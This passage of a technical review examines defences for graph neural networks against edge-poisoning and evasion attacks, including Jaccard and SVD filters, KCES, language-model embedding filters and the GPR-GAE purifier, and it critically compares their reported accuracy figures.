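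Removing the fragile nodes also made the network better at classifying the others. The defence removed five percent of the 2,485 papers, or about 124, and classified 201 more test papers correctly under Metattack and 245 more under Nettack. Even if all 124 removed papers were in the test set and the vote corrected every one of them, at least 77 of the extra correct predictions under Metattack, and 121 under Nettack, must be for papers that stayed in the graph.

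The choice of nodes also matters. Under Metattack, accuracy fell slightly when Wang set aside the same number of random nodes, and much more when Wang set aside the most stable nodes. This control is better evidence for the node scores than the test on images. SHERD fails the same control under PGD on Cora and Citeseer.

On the clean graph, the defence lost 107 correct predictions, or 5.4 percentage points, which is a lot for a method that sets aside 5% of the nodes. If the papers set aside were spread evenly, about 99 of them were in the test set, and the undefended network would already have misclassified some of those. Some of the loss must then have fallen on papers that stayed in the graph but were missing useful neighbours.

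A defender who does not know whether anyone has tampered with the graph must weigh this loss against the gain. Against Metattack at this strength, the defence raises expected accuracy only if the chance of an attack is above 107/(107 + 201), or about 35%. Against Nettack, the threshold is about 30%.

Wang also tested a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, and GPR-GNN, which first transforms each node's features separately and then spreads the results over several steps with learned weights. The defence improved accuracy under attack for the GCN and both of these networks on Cora and Citeseer, but the loss of accuracy on unattacked graphs varied with the network, and in some cases there was none. The 35% threshold is therefore specific to this GCN on Cora, and a defender would have to measure the loss for the network in use.

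The absolute accuracy under attack is low. Metattack changed 10% of the edges in Wang's test. With the same kind of data split and the same budget on Cora, *SFR-GNN* (2024) reports 82.1% for its own defence and between 69% and 81% for the others it tested. Wang's 66.45% is below all of these. The attacked graphs may differ, since Metattack has several variants, and Wang's GCN was small, with only eight hidden values per node. Still, the ten-point gain starts from an unusually weak baseline.

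Single runs are also weaker evidence than is usual for this test. *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks* (2020), whose data split Wang follows, reports averages over ten runs with standard deviations. Gains of 10 and 12 points are probably too large to be due to chance, but the smaller differences between defences could easily be due to it.

Neither attack was adapted to the defence. An attacker who knew about it could try to forge edges that keep the target's score just outside the top 5%, or make legitimate nodes look fragile so that the defence removes them. Spreading the damage might also work, because a 10% budget on this graph allows about 507 edge changes, which can touch many more than 124 nodes.

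### Fragile nodes as training examples

Wang's defence improves a GNN by keeping the most fragile nodes out of training, which seems to contradict Wang's other finding that training on the most fragile samples helps. Cheng and colleagues also focused on fragile samples when they trained image classifiers on attacked images, using larger perturbations for the images with the highest SPADE scores. On the digit set MNIST, this gave 88.5% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 83.1% when they assigned the larger perturbations at random.

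Setting fragile nodes aside hurts the GCN on clean Cora but helps it on attacked Cora, probably because a node can have a high score for two different reasons. On a clean graph, a fragile node may simply lie near the boundary between two classes, and its genuine label and links help the network learn where that boundary is. A node on an attacked graph may instead be fragile because someone has forged its links, so what the network learns from it is partly false. A defender cannot tell from the score which of these situations applies.

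The two findings also concern mostly different nodes. Wang's split uses 10% of the papers for training, so if the 124 fragile papers are typical, about 12 of them supply training labels. The other 112 or so affect the network only through the messages they pass to their neighbours. A defence could keep the fragile training nodes for their labels and cut off the fragile unlabelled ones. Comparing this with removing all the fragile nodes would show whether the benefit comes from cleaner labels or cleaner messages.

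### Pruning edges: stability without a gain

In another paper from December 2025, *Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses*, Wang applies the score to edges. The input graph is now the citation graph, and an edge scores high if it joins two papers whose learned representations are far apart. The defence deletes the highest-scoring 20% of edges and trains a GCN on the rest. The abstract mentions three GNN architectures, but the experiments cover only one GCN on Citeseer.

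The attack adds edges after training. It links each test paper that the GCN classifies correctly to the paper of a different class with the most similar representation. It adds at most 678 edges, 14.9% of the number in the original graph. Wang added the same edges to the original graph and the pruned one.

| Edges added | Accuracy on the original graph | Accuracy on the pruned graph |
|---|---|---|
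| none | 68.4% | 66.2% |
| 5% | 67.6% | 66.3% |
| 10% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| 14.9% (the maximum) | 66.2% | 66.3% |

The pruned graph's accuracy hardly changes under attack, which *Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses* presents as a substantial improvement in robustness. This result shows stability, meaning that the model's accuracy under attack is close to its own clean accuracy. It doesn't establish a gain, which requires higher accuracy under attack than the undefended model has. A network that ignored every edge would be perfectly stable, even if its accuracy were poor.

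Here the defence lowers accuracy by 2.2 points before any attack, which is as much as the strongest attack lowers the undefended network's accuracy. With 5% or 10% of edges added, the undefended network is still more accurate, by 1.3 and 1.1 points respectively. Under the strongest attack, the defended network is more accurate by 0.1 points, which is one paper in Citeseer's standard test set of 1,000.

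A difference that small is not meaningful, especially given how Wang chose the figures. For each graph, the paper reports the best test accuracy during 200 epochs of training. Researchers normally use the validation nodes to decide when to stop training, and look at the test nodes only once. Picking the best test result makes both networks look somewhat better than they would be in use, possibly by different amounts.

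The attack is also mild, because it links each paper to the most similar one of another class, and averaging in a similar representation changes little. This may be why the undefended GCN lost only 2.2 points after the attack added 678 false edges. The attacker in the toy example instead chose the neighbour with the most extreme score.

Wang pruned the graph before adding the false edges, so every edge that the defence deleted was genuine, which makes the test harder to interpret. Pruning after the attack could remove some false edges, but it would probably miss most of them, because they join papers with similar representations and the score flags edges whose ends are far apart.

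## Deleting suspicious edges by a fixed rule

Wang's edge pruning needs a trained network to score each link. Two older filters, both baselines for SHERD, need only the graph and its features. GCN-Jaccard (2019) deletes edges between nodes that have few features in common. GCN-SVD (2020) keeps only the strongest patterns in the adjacency matrix. Both clean the graph once before training an ordinary GCN on it, so they can defend against poisoning.

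### GCN-Jaccard: deleting links between papers with no shared words

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, arrived at their filter through an experiment on a single paper in Cora. (They call the graph Cora-ML, but it is the size of Cora.) After Nettack tampered with the graph, a GCN misclassified the paper with a confidence of 0.998. When they let the GCN learn a weight for every edge, it classified the paper correctly with a confidence of 0.912. Most of the edges that joined the paper to others with no words in common received low weights, and the attacker had added all of those edges.

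Learned weights add parameters to the model, so Wu and colleagues replaced them with a fixed rule. (GNNGuard later moved the filtering back inside the network.) The rule uses the Jaccard similarity of the two papers that an edge connects:

J(u, v) = M₁₁ / (M₁₁ + M₁₀ + M₀₁)

Here M₁₁ is the number of words that occur in both papers, M₁₀ the number that occur only in u, and M₀₁ the number that occur only in v. Words that occur in neither paper do not count. With a vocabulary of eight words, three papers might look like this:

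- u = 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 0
- v = 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 0
- w = 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 0

Papers u and v share two words, u has two more and v has one more, so J(u, v) = 2/(2 + 2 + 1) = 0.4. Papers u and w share none, so J(u, w) = 0. Wu and colleagues deleted only edges with a similarity of zero. That threshold keeps the edge u–v and deletes u–w, while a threshold of 0.5 would delete both.

Similarities between real papers are often much lower than 0.4. In one example from Wu and colleagues, Nettack attacked a paper with three neighbours. It deleted the link to a neighbour that they count as similar, with a similarity of 0.113, and added links to two papers with a similarity of zero. The filter removes both false links but cannot restore the one Nettack deleted.

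The filter assumes that genuine neighbours share features, so it cannot be used on some graphs. PoliticalBlogs, a network of US political blogs, has no node features. The usual substitute gives each blog a single feature that no other blog has, so any two blogs have a similarity of zero and the filter would delete every edge. *GARNET* (2022), which proposes a different low-rank defence, notes that GCN-Jaccard also performs rather poorly on heterophilous graphs.

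### GCN-SVD: keeping only the strongest patterns

Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues, in *All You Need Is Low (Rank)* (2020), proposed a filter that works without node features. It uses the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes the adjacency matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

A = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

Each pair of vectors u, v describes one pattern of links, and its singular value σ measures the pattern's strength. GCN-SVD keeps only the r strongest patterns. Entezari and colleagues tried r = 5, 10, 15 and 50, and 10 worked best. They treated the feature matrix the same way.

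A large group of nodes with many links among themselves produces a stronger pattern than a few links around one node. Suppose ten papers all link to one another. Their strongest pattern has a singular value of 9. Elsewhere in the graph, paper *t* has two genuine links, and an attacker adds four false ones. If none of *t*'s six neighbours has any other links, the strongest pattern in these six links has a singular value of √6, or about 2.4. A rank-1 approximation keeps only the pattern with the value 9, so every link within the group survives with a weight of 0.9 and the four false links disappear.

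The two genuine links of *t* disappear as well, so the GCN has to classify *t* from *t*'s own features. The approximation removes weak edges whether they are false or genuine, and the genuine links of an ordinary paper are usually weak. *Topological Effects on Attacks Against Vertex Classification* (2020) suggests that high-degree nodes often dominate low-rank approximations, which would leave little room for the links of other nodes.

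The argument that Entezari and colleagues give for the defence covers only the attacker's changes. Nettack's budget in their tests was the target's degree d plus two. If all these changes are links at the target, their leading singular value is √(d + 2). The approximation should remove them if this is below σᵣ, the weakest singular value it keeps, which means that

d < σᵣ² − 2

The defence may therefore fail for targets with many neighbours. They estimate that at r = 10, fewer than 0.4% of nodes in each of their three graphs have degree at least σᵣ².

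The filter also makes a sparse graph dense, because the approximation gives almost every pair of nodes a small weight. PubMed's roughly 44,000 edges become about 389 million entries. *GARNET* cites this as a reason low-rank filters are hard to use on large graphs.

### The original results

The two papers report these accuracies, in percent, for a GCN with and without the filter. Nettack changed the graph before training and did not take the filter into account.

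| Filter | Graph | Clean, unfiltered | Clean, filtered | Nettack, unfiltered | Nettack, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN-Jaccard | Cora | 80.9 | 80.7 | 2.5 | 60.0 |
| GCN-Jaccard | Citeseer | 69.5 | 69.6 | 2.5 | 77.5 |
| GCN-SVD | Cora-ML | 82 | 76 | 1 | 59 |
| GCN-SVD | Citeseer | 83 | 80 | 2 | 64 |
| GCN-SVD | PoliticalBlogs | 90 | 84 | 6 or 9 | 62 |

(Entezari and colleagues give both 6% and 9% for the undefended network on PoliticalBlogs.)

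GCN-Jaccard's clean figures measure general accuracy, but its attacked figures cover only 40 chosen targets, which is why accuracy on Citeseer can be higher under attack than without one. On Cora, the filter raised the number of correctly classified targets from 1 to 24 out of 40. Wu and colleagues do not state the attacker's budget. They also left out clean runs with an accuracy of 75% or less on Cora and 65% or less on Citeseer, so any very bad runs caused by the filter would be missing from the table.

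The GCN-SVD figures all cover target nodes, which makes the loss of accuracy easier to see. The filter lowers clean accuracy by three to six points. The attack then lowers it by another 16 to 22 points, far more than expected if the defence failed only for the few nodes above the degree limit. One likely reason is that the argument relies on the attack being separate from the genuine graph, but a false edge from *t* to a member of the group of ten would become part of that group's pattern and partly survive the filter.

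Entezari and colleagues also built an attack against their own defence. LowBlow puts the attacker's changes into the strong patterns that the filter keeps, and it cut the defended GCN's accuracy to between 31% and 38%. They argued that a defender could notice LowBlow because it alters the degrees of the best-connected nodes. They added that the filter works again if the attacker has to preserve the degree distribution. However, the filter later failed when Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked it adaptively.

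GCN-SVD also performs poorly against sophisticated global attacks, which target the whole graph. *Efficient Low-Rank GNN Defense Against Structural Attacks* (2023) attributes this to filtering the graph separately from training the model.

### What a threshold gets wrong

Any fixed cut-off deletes some true edges and keeps some false ones, and moving it reduces one error but increases the other. With GCN-Jaccard's threshold of zero, a false edge survives if the two papers share a single word, and an attacker who knows the rule can look for papers of another class that share a word with the target. Raising the threshold to 0.15 would make this harder but would also delete true edges like the one with a similarity of 0.113.

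Because genuine edges usually far outnumber false ones, even an accurate filter can delete mostly genuine edges. The largest connected component of Cora has 5,069 edges. If an attacker adds 5% more, or 253, a filter that catches 90% of false edges and wrongly deletes 10% of genuine ones will delete 228 false edges and 507 genuine ones. If the attacker adds 25%, or 1,267, the same filter will delete 1,140 false edges and the same 507 genuine ones. Filters therefore look better in tests with large attack budgets, and on a clean graph they delete only genuine edges.

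A filter that mostly deletes true edges can still raise accuracy, because a true edge may matter less to the classifier than a false one. But a fixed rule doesn't account for which edges the classifier needs. Jin and colleagues give this as a reason to learn the cleaned graph and the GNN's weights together, as their method Pro-GNN does. Pro-GNN is slow because it has to work on the whole adjacency matrix at every training step. Trained purifiers such as GPR-GAE instead learn how to clean the graph.

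### KCES: scoring edges without training

Jia, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *KCES*, kept the fixed rule but replaced similarity with a score from learning theory. The score measures how much deleting an edge changes the difficulty of the classification problem. To compute it, KCES first averages each node's features with those of its neighbours and scales the result to length one. It then fills a matrix H with an entry for each pair of nodes,

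H_ij = c(π − arccos c) / 2π

where c is the cosine similarity of the two nodes' averaged features. With N nodes and a vector y of class labels, the graph's complexity is

GKC = 2 yᵀH⁻¹y / N

The GKC is low if nodes with similar features have the same label. KCES groups the nodes by K-means and uses the groups in place of true labels. It scores each edge by the absolute difference between the GKC with and without that edge, then deletes a chosen share of the edges, starting with the highest scores.

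For example, two nodes with a cosine similarity of 0.5 and labels of +1 or −1 have a complexity of 3 if their labels agree and 6 if they differ. If deleting the edge between them lowers their similarity to zero, the complexity becomes 4 in both cases. The edge then scores |3 − 4| = 1 if the labels agree and |6 − 4| = 2 if they differ. The harmful edge, which joins nodes with different labels, ranks higher, but the useful edge also gets a positive score because the formula takes the absolute value of the change in complexity.

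Jia and colleagues prove that a lower GKC gives a lower upper bound on the error of a simplified two-layer GNN. However, their bound for the graph after a deletion becomes looser as the deleted edge's score rises, so it does not prove that deleting high-scoring edges helps. The evidence that it helps is experimental. On Cora and PubMed, deleting the highest-scoring edges worked better than deleting edges at random, and deleting the lowest-scoring edges worked worst, both on clean graphs and under Metattack.

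The main comparison covers five graphs, including Flickr, a social network with 7,575 nodes and 239,738 edges. Each cell gives accuracy on the clean graph, followed by accuracy after Metattack changed 25% of the edges.

| Graph | GCN | GCN-Jaccard | GCN-SVD | KCES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.7 / 53.1 | 82.7 / 75.3 | 78.2 / 61.9 | 84.0 / 83.0 |
| Citeseer | 72.5 / 57.6 | 73.0 / 70.1 | 69.6 / 66.3 | 73.0 / 71.9 |
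| PubMed | 85.7 / 46.1 | 86.2 / 84.2 | 84.5 / 82.8 | 86.2 / 86.5 |
| PoliticalBlogs | 95.7 / 63.1 | not applicable | 94.7 / 81.3 | 96.0 / 82.7 |
| Flickr | 56.2 / 36.9 | 74.0 / 74.9 | 60.5 / 59.1 | 76.3 / 76.6 |

Jia and colleagues also tested four other kinds of tampering, including Nettack, DICE and random changes. KCES had the highest accuracy in 27 of the 30 combinations of graph and attack, counting the clean graphs. Under Metattack, it beat GCN-Jaccard by nearly eight points on Cora but by only about two on Citeseer, PubMed and Flickr. GCN-Jaccard, a simple filter from 2019, is therefore still a strong baseline against attacks that aren't designed to evade it. None of the attacks tested was designed to evade KCES either.

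On Flickr, both GCN-Jaccard and KCES raise clean accuracy by at least 17 points. Many of Flickr's edges apparently lower a GCN's accuracy even without an attack, so high accuracy under attack on this dataset is not purely a sign of robustness.

KCES requires no training, but a defender still has to decide how many edges to delete. Jia and colleagues deleted 25% on Cora and 75% on PubMed when they compared the scores of clean and attacked graphs. They chose these percentages after trying 19 values on graphs attacked with Metattack, but a real defender would not know which attack to tune for. The method may also be slow, because the published algorithm builds and inverts an N × N matrix for every edge. Jia and colleagues note that KCES does not address attacks on node features.

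### Filtering by language-model embeddings

Word overlap is a crude measure of similarity, since two papers on the same topic may use different words. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (Ma, Wang and Yan, 2026) instead used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers. The filter deletes an edge if the cosine similarity between the embeddings of its two nodes is below a threshold. The GCN also uses the embeddings as node features.

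Ma and colleagues tried embeddings from two sources, TAPE and E5-Large. In TAPE, GPT-3.5 writes an explanation of each text, and a smaller language model turns both into numbers. E5-Large is an embedding model with 300 million parameters that uses only the text. They compared the filter with two other defences. SimP-GCN, an input-level defence, aims to preserve the similarity between nodes' features, and RGCN, a model-level defence, is a robust architecture.

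The test graphs were Cora, PubMed, a network of 12,011 Amazon products (Ogbn-products) and a citation network of 13,167 computer science papers from 2023 or later (Tape-arxiv23). The table gives accuracy in percent. The attacked rows show accuracy after Metattack changed 20% of the edges.

| Method | Cora | PubMed | Ogbn-products | Tape-arxiv23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN with simple features, clean | 81.0 | 86.2 | 66.0 | 57.7 |
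| GCN with simple features, attacked | 74.6 | 74.1 | 63.8 | 51.0 |
| SimP-GCN, attacked | 42.9 | 84.3 | 58.5 | 47.4 |
| RGCN, attacked | 77.4 | 71.5 | 45.4 | 42.9 |
| GCN with TAPE, clean | 81.7 | 93.1 | 85.9 | 74.5 |
| GCN with TAPE, attacked | 78.0 | 84.9 | 84.3 | 71.3 |
| GCN with TAPE, attacked and filtered | 77.9 | 94.2 | 86.3 | 74.9 |
| GCN with E5-Large, clean | 84.4 | 93.1 | 85.0 | 73.1 |
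| GCN with E5-Large, attacked | 80.6 | 84.7 | 83.2 | 70.0 |
| GCN with E5-Large, attacked and filtered | 81.7 | 94.0 | 84.3 | 73.1 |

The filtered models are far more accurate than SimP-GCN and RGCN on three of the four graphs, but much of that lead comes from the embeddings, which the rival defences did not use. On Tape-arxiv23, replacing the simple features with TAPE's raises accuracy under attack by 20 points, and filtering adds another 3.6. SimP-GCN's result on Cora also looks like a problem with its settings, because its accuracy was between 40% and 43% under all three attacks in the comparison, while the undefended GCN never fell below 68%.

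The filter itself helps most on PubMed, where it adds 9.3 points with either model. TAPE's embeddings separate PubMed's classes unusually well. On average, 92% of a paper's nearest neighbours by embedding belong to its own class, compared with 76% for the simple features. An edge between papers with dissimilar embeddings is therefore very likely to connect different classes. On Cora, the filter adds about one point with E5-Large and nothing with TAPE.

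In four cases, the filtered model on the attacked graph beats the unfiltered model on the clean one by 0.4 to 1.1 points: TAPE on PubMed, Ogbn-products and Tape-arxiv23, and E5-Large on PubMed. The filter probably deletes some genuine links between classes along with the false ones, and those genuine links would hurt a GCN even without an attack. Running the filter on the clean graphs would show how much of the gain comes from deleting them.

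The threshold remains hard to choose. Ma and colleagues found that the best value depends on the graph, and that more homophilous graphs typically need a lower one. A defender would have to estimate homophily from a graph in which the attacker may already have reduced it. The attacker may also be able to edit the text used to produce the embeddings. When Ma and colleagues combined Metattack with reworded training texts on PubMed, the accuracy of the unfiltered GCN with E5-Large fell from 84.7% to 77.1%.

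## A trained purifier: GPR-GAE

A fixed rule works the same way on every graph, and someone has to choose its threshold. In *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks*, Lee and Park (2025) replaced the rule with a second neural network, GPR-GAE, which learns to tell genuine edges from added ones by training on damaged copies of a clean graph, without using class labels. After GPR-GAE cleans a graph, an ordinary GNN that has never trained on an attacked graph classifies the nodes.

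Lee and Park designed GPR-GAE as an alternative to adversarial training, which Xu and colleagues had tried on a GCN. Adversarial training alternates between attacking the current network and adjusting its weights to reduce its errors on the attacked graph.

### The argument for two networks

Lee and Park argue that a single network trained for both accuracy and robustness has to give up some of one to get more of the other. Adversarial training minimises the loss under the worst attack within the budget,

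L = max over G′ of [ average of ℓ(f(G′, v), y_v) over all nodes v ]

where G′ is an attacked version of the graph G, f is the network, y_v is the true class of node v and ℓ is the penalty for a poor prediction. Lee and Park call a node affected if the attacker changed something within range of its messages, which means two steps for a two-layer GCN. With λ as the share of unaffected nodes, their theorem splits the loss in two:

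L = λ · [ average loss of unaffected nodes on G ] + (1 − λ) · max over G′ of [ average loss of affected nodes on G′ ]

They call the first part the accuracy term and the second the robustness term.

The proof has a gap. For any single attacked graph, the split holds because the average over all nodes is a weighted average of the two groups' averages. But different attacks affect different nodes, so λ and both groups change with G′, and the proof can't move the maximum inside the second term as if they were fixed. The equation does hold if G′ is the worst attack and the two groups are defined by that attack.

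Even then, it does not establish a trade-off, because one network may be able to lower both terms. The weights are also a poor guide to practice. Two of the networks that Lee and Park tested, GPR-GNN and the similar APPNP, which uses fixed weights for the steps, pass messages over ten steps. If an attack changes a fifth of the edges, as in their adversarial training, nearly every connected node in Cora is within ten steps of a change. λ is then close to zero, and the accuracy term almost vanishes. Yet adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of these two networks by at most 1.6 points, and in one case raised it slightly.

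The trade-off therefore rests on a separate argument, which Lee and Park make informally. A heavy attack can change a node's neighbourhood so much that the original class no longer fits it. Training a network to predict that class anyway teaches it something false about clean graphs. Adversarial training usually keeps the attack budget small for this reason, which leaves the network exposed to larger attacks.

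Good evidence supports the first part of this. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) generated artificial graphs where they could compute each node's most likely class before and after an attack. In one setting, a perfect classifier would reach 68.4% accuracy from features alone and 91.7% from features and edges together. Linking a node to one node of the other class changed its most likely class in 9.1% of cases. Adding as many such links as the node's degree plus two, which is Nettack's usual budget, changed it in 99.4%.

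The same paper proves that the conflict is avoidable in principle, if a robust network is defined as one that keeps its prediction when the most likely class stays the same and changes it when that class changes. Under this definition, the most accurate classifier for a newly added node is also robust. The proof assumes that the available networks include an ideal classifier, which may not be true of real GNNs.

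In practice the conflict looks small. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) raised GPR-GNN's accuracy on PubMed under a PR-BCD attack from 42.7% to 68.8%, and its clean accuracy from 78.8% to 80.4%. On Squirrel, clean accuracy fell from 40.4% to 38.4%. Part of the rise on PubMed may come from pseudo-labels, which their method also uses. A first network guesses the classes of the unlabelled nodes, and the final network trains on those guesses.

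A separate purifier has a trade-off of its own in any case, because it can remove genuine edges just as the fixed filters do.

### How GPR-GAE learns to clean a graph

Each round of training damages the clean graph at random:

1. Add random false edges, 1.5 times as many as there are genuine ones.
2. Remove 20% of the genuine edges and 20% of the false ones.
3. Give each remaining edge a random weight, with the largest possible weight three times the smallest.

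A graph with 100 genuine edges keeps 80 of them and gains 120 false ones. This damages the graph far more than any attack in the tests does, but no attacker chose which edges to change.

The purifier then computes several representations of each node. Let S = D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2), which is the GCN's rescaled adjacency matrix without the edges from nodes to themselves, and let H⁽⁰⁾ = XW be the transformed features. Filter k computes

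H_k = γ_k,0 H⁽⁰⁾ + γ_k,1 S H⁽⁰⁾ + … + γ_k,k Sᵏ H⁽⁰⁾

The term with Sᵐ brings in information from m steps away, and the learned coefficient γ_k,m sets how much that information counts. The weighted sum is a generalised PageRank filter, which is also what GPR-GNN uses. GPR-GAE has eight of these filters, with ranges from zero to seven steps, and concatenates their outputs.

The coefficients can be negative, which matters for finding false edges. Suppose an attacker links two otherwise isolated nodes with scores of +1 and −1. A GCN layer averages each node with its neighbour, so both end up at 0 and the difference between them is lost. A filter with coefficients of +1 for the node itself and −1 for its neighbour gives +2 and −2, which makes the difference easier to see. When Lee and Park replaced the filters with a two-layer GCN, the purifier did poorly on attacked graphs.

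Finally, a small network takes the representations of an edge's two endpoints and outputs a score between 0 and 1. It scores each edge in both directions and averages the two scores. Training pushes the scores of all the original edges, including those removed in step 2, towards 1 and the scores of the false edges towards 0.

### Cleaning in several passes

GPR-GAE cleans a graph repeatedly. If f is now the purifier and G(t) is the graph after t passes, the update is

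G(t+1) = G(t) + α ( f(G(t)) − G(t) )

where the step size α lies between 0 and 1. If an edge has a weight of 1 and the purifier gives it a score of 0.2, the new weight is 0.6 with α = 0.5 and 0.2 with α = 1. Lee and Park used α = 1 in their main tests, so each pass simply replaces the graph with the purifier's output. They stopped after five passes, or earlier if the graph had almost stopped changing.

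The purifier passes the fractional weights to the classifier without fully keeping or deleting any edge. Its stated computational complexity grows with the number of edges, not the number of node pairs, so it apparently only reweights existing edges and cannot restore deleted ones.

Lee and Park prove that the passes converge if the purifier is a contraction near the attacked graph. This means that there is a constant L below 1 such that, for any two graphs in that region,

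‖f(G₁) − f(G₂)‖ ≤ L ‖G₁ − G₂‖

Each update then multiplies the distance between two graphs by at most 1 − α(1 − L). With α = 1 and L = 0.4, five updates leave about 1% of the original distance to the final graph.

The theorem doesn't specify what that final graph looks like. A purifier that returned the same useless graph for every input would satisfy the assumption with L = 0. In arguing for the assumption, Lee and Park also suppose that the purifier leaves the clean graph unchanged. If both conditions held for every attack they tested, the passes would converge to the clean graph, and purification would undo the attacks almost completely. Purification doesn't undo the attacks that fully, so at least one of the conditions must fail for some of them.

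The GPR-GAE paper checked the contraction on six graphs by adding random edges to each test graph and comparing 100 pairs of the resulting graphs. The largest L for each graph ranged from 0.28 on Citeseer to 0.46 on Cora-ML. Random edges are a weak test, because an attacker would look for the edges that make L large.

### Accuracy under adaptive attack

All of Lee and Park's tests use evasion attacks in an inductive setting, where the test nodes are absent from the graph during training. This matters because a model that has seen the clean test graph can memorise it, ignore the attacker's changes and appear perfectly robust, as Gosch and colleagues showed in their work on adversarial training. They also found that most of the gain Xu and colleagues reported came from pseudo-labels, which leak information about the clean test nodes.

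The table gives accuracy on Cora, in percent, under adaptive PR-BCD attacks. The attack budget is a share of the edges around the test nodes. Cora's test set has about 270 papers, so if their degrees are typical, a budget of 0.5 allows about 260 changes, roughly one per test paper. EvenNet and Soft-Median are robust architectures. EvenNet ignores neighbours an odd number of steps away, and Soft-Median replaces the average over neighbours with a soft version of the median.

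| Model | Clean | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 79.4 | 60.1 | 46.9 | 29.3 |
| GCN, adversarial training | 80.3 | 64.0 | 51.7 | 34.6 |
| GCN with GPR-GAE | 79.4 | 75.6 | 69.7 | 61.3 |
| GAT | 76.4 | 50.5 | 36.2 | 21.4 |
| GAT, adversarial training | 78.8 | 62.1 | 51.2 | 39.0 |
| GAT with GPR-GAE | 76.0 | 71.8 | 65.1 | 59.9 |
| GPR-GNN | 81.4 | 63.0 | 49.4 | 33.1 |
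| GPR-GNN, adversarial training | 79.5 | 68.0 | 61.1 | 48.5 |
| GPR-GNN with GPR-GAE | 81.6 | 77.0 | 70.6 | 64.2 |
| APPNP | 82.1 | 64.5 | 50.9 | 32.6 |
| APPNP, adversarial training | 81.2 | 67.6 | 55.3 | 37.8 |
| APPNP with GPR-GAE | 81.6 | 77.1 | 72.4 | 64.3 |
| EvenNet | 81.4 | 65.7 | 51.7 | 35.6 |
| Soft-Median | 77.4 | 67.3 | 60.0 | 48.2 |

The purifier gives the highest accuracy under attack at every budget, with every classifier. At a budget of 0.5, it beats the best adversarially trained network by 15.7 points. That comparison is somewhat unequal, because the adversarial training used attacks with a budget of only 0.2, while the purifier trained on much heavier random damage. But the purifier also leads by nine points at a budget of 0.1. The lead does not depend on a weak baseline, since Gosch and colleagues' own adversarially trained GPR-GNN reached 71.9% and 66.3% on Cora at budgets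 of 0.1 and 0.25, still four to five points below GPR-GNN with the purifier.

Lee and Park report that the purifier lowers clean accuracy by at most 0.9 points, and their figures for Cora are consistent with this. They paired the purifier with each of the four classifiers, with and without pseudo-labels. The largest loss was for the GCN with pseudo-labels, from 82.5% to 81.6%, and four of the eight combinations showed no loss. Adversarial training with PR-BCD lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 to 2.2 points compared with the same networks trained on pseudo-labels alone. Most of these figures have standard deviations of one to two points, so the difference in clean accuracy between the two approaches is hard to distinguish from noise, while the purifier's advantage under attack is much clearer.

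The purifier did even better against LR-BCD, a variant of PR-BCD that also limits the changes at each node. At a budget of 0.5, accuracy was between 67% and 77% with the purifier, compared with 63% for the best adversarially trained network.

### How the attack dealt with the purifier

A purifier that deletes edges outright hinders a gradient attack, because the choice to keep or delete an edge has no useful gradient. GPR-GAE uses fractional weights instead, so the attacker could differentiate through the purifier and the classifier together. Lee and Park tried eight loss functions and three block sizes for the PR-BCD attack, and chose settings separately for the purifier and for the other defences.

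The attacks used the same learning-rate setting throughout, however, which may have favoured GPR-GAE. If each pass contracts distances to 40%, the gradient propagated back through five passes may shrink to 1% of its original size. An attack with a fixed learning rate would then make slow progress. Tuning that rate for GPR-GAE would show how much of its robustness remains.

Attacking through the purifier also takes a lot of memory. Lee and Park could not run such an attack on OGB-arXiv, a citation network of 169,343 papers, and suggest this could count as an advantage. The advantage is limited, since an attacker can still compute the changes against an ordinary GCN and transfer them.

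### Results on other graphs

GPR-GAE again beat both ordinary and adversarial training under adaptive PR-BCD attacks on Citeseer, Cora-ML and PubMed, with all four classifiers. It also did so on Chameleon, a heterophilous graph where similarity filters tend to fail.

Lee and Park compared GPR-GAE with other purifiers only under transfer attacks from a GCN. One of these purifiers, GOOD-AT, is also trained, and learns to recognise the edges that PGD adds when attacking a GCN. The table gives accuracy in percent. GCN-SVD and GOOD-AT ran out of memory on OGB-arXiv.

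| Graph | Budget | GCN | GCN-Jaccard | GCN-SVD | GOOD-AT | EvenNet | Soft-Median | GCN with GPR-GAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | none | 71.5 | 69.8 | 66.7 | 68.1 | 72.9 | 71.7 | 71.2 |
| Citeseer | 0.25 | 40.0 | 50.4 | 59.8 | 60.8 | 57.0 | 52.1 | 68.7 |
| Citeseer | 0.5 | 25.3 | 40.6 | 46.7 | 56.6 | 48.0 | 37.5 | 66.4 |
| PubMed | none | 75.1 | 74.3 | 70.7 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
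| PubMed | 0.25 | 37.1 | 46.4 | 68.0 | 70.5 | 64.5 | 53.5 | 73.5 |
| PubMed | 0.5 | 24.1 | 36.0 | 61.4 | 68.9 | 57.3 | 40.2 | 72.0 |
| OGB-arXiv | none | 70.8 | 67.6 | – | – | 66.2 | 70.5 | 69.1 |
| OGB-arXiv | 0.25 | 43.1 | 43.9 | – | – | 46.7 | 44.4 | 49.2 |
| OGB-arXiv | 0.5 | 33.1 | 35.0 | – | – | 39.0 | 35.7 | 42.3 |

GPR-GAE is the most accurate method under attack on all three graphs, but it is far less effective on OGB-arXiv, the largest. At a budget of 0.25, it recovers 28.7 of the 31.5 accuracy points that the GCN loses on Citeseer, but only 6.1 of the 27.7 lost on OGB-arXiv. It also lowers clean accuracy on OGB-arXiv by 1.7 points, so the maximum loss of 0.9 points applies only to Cora.

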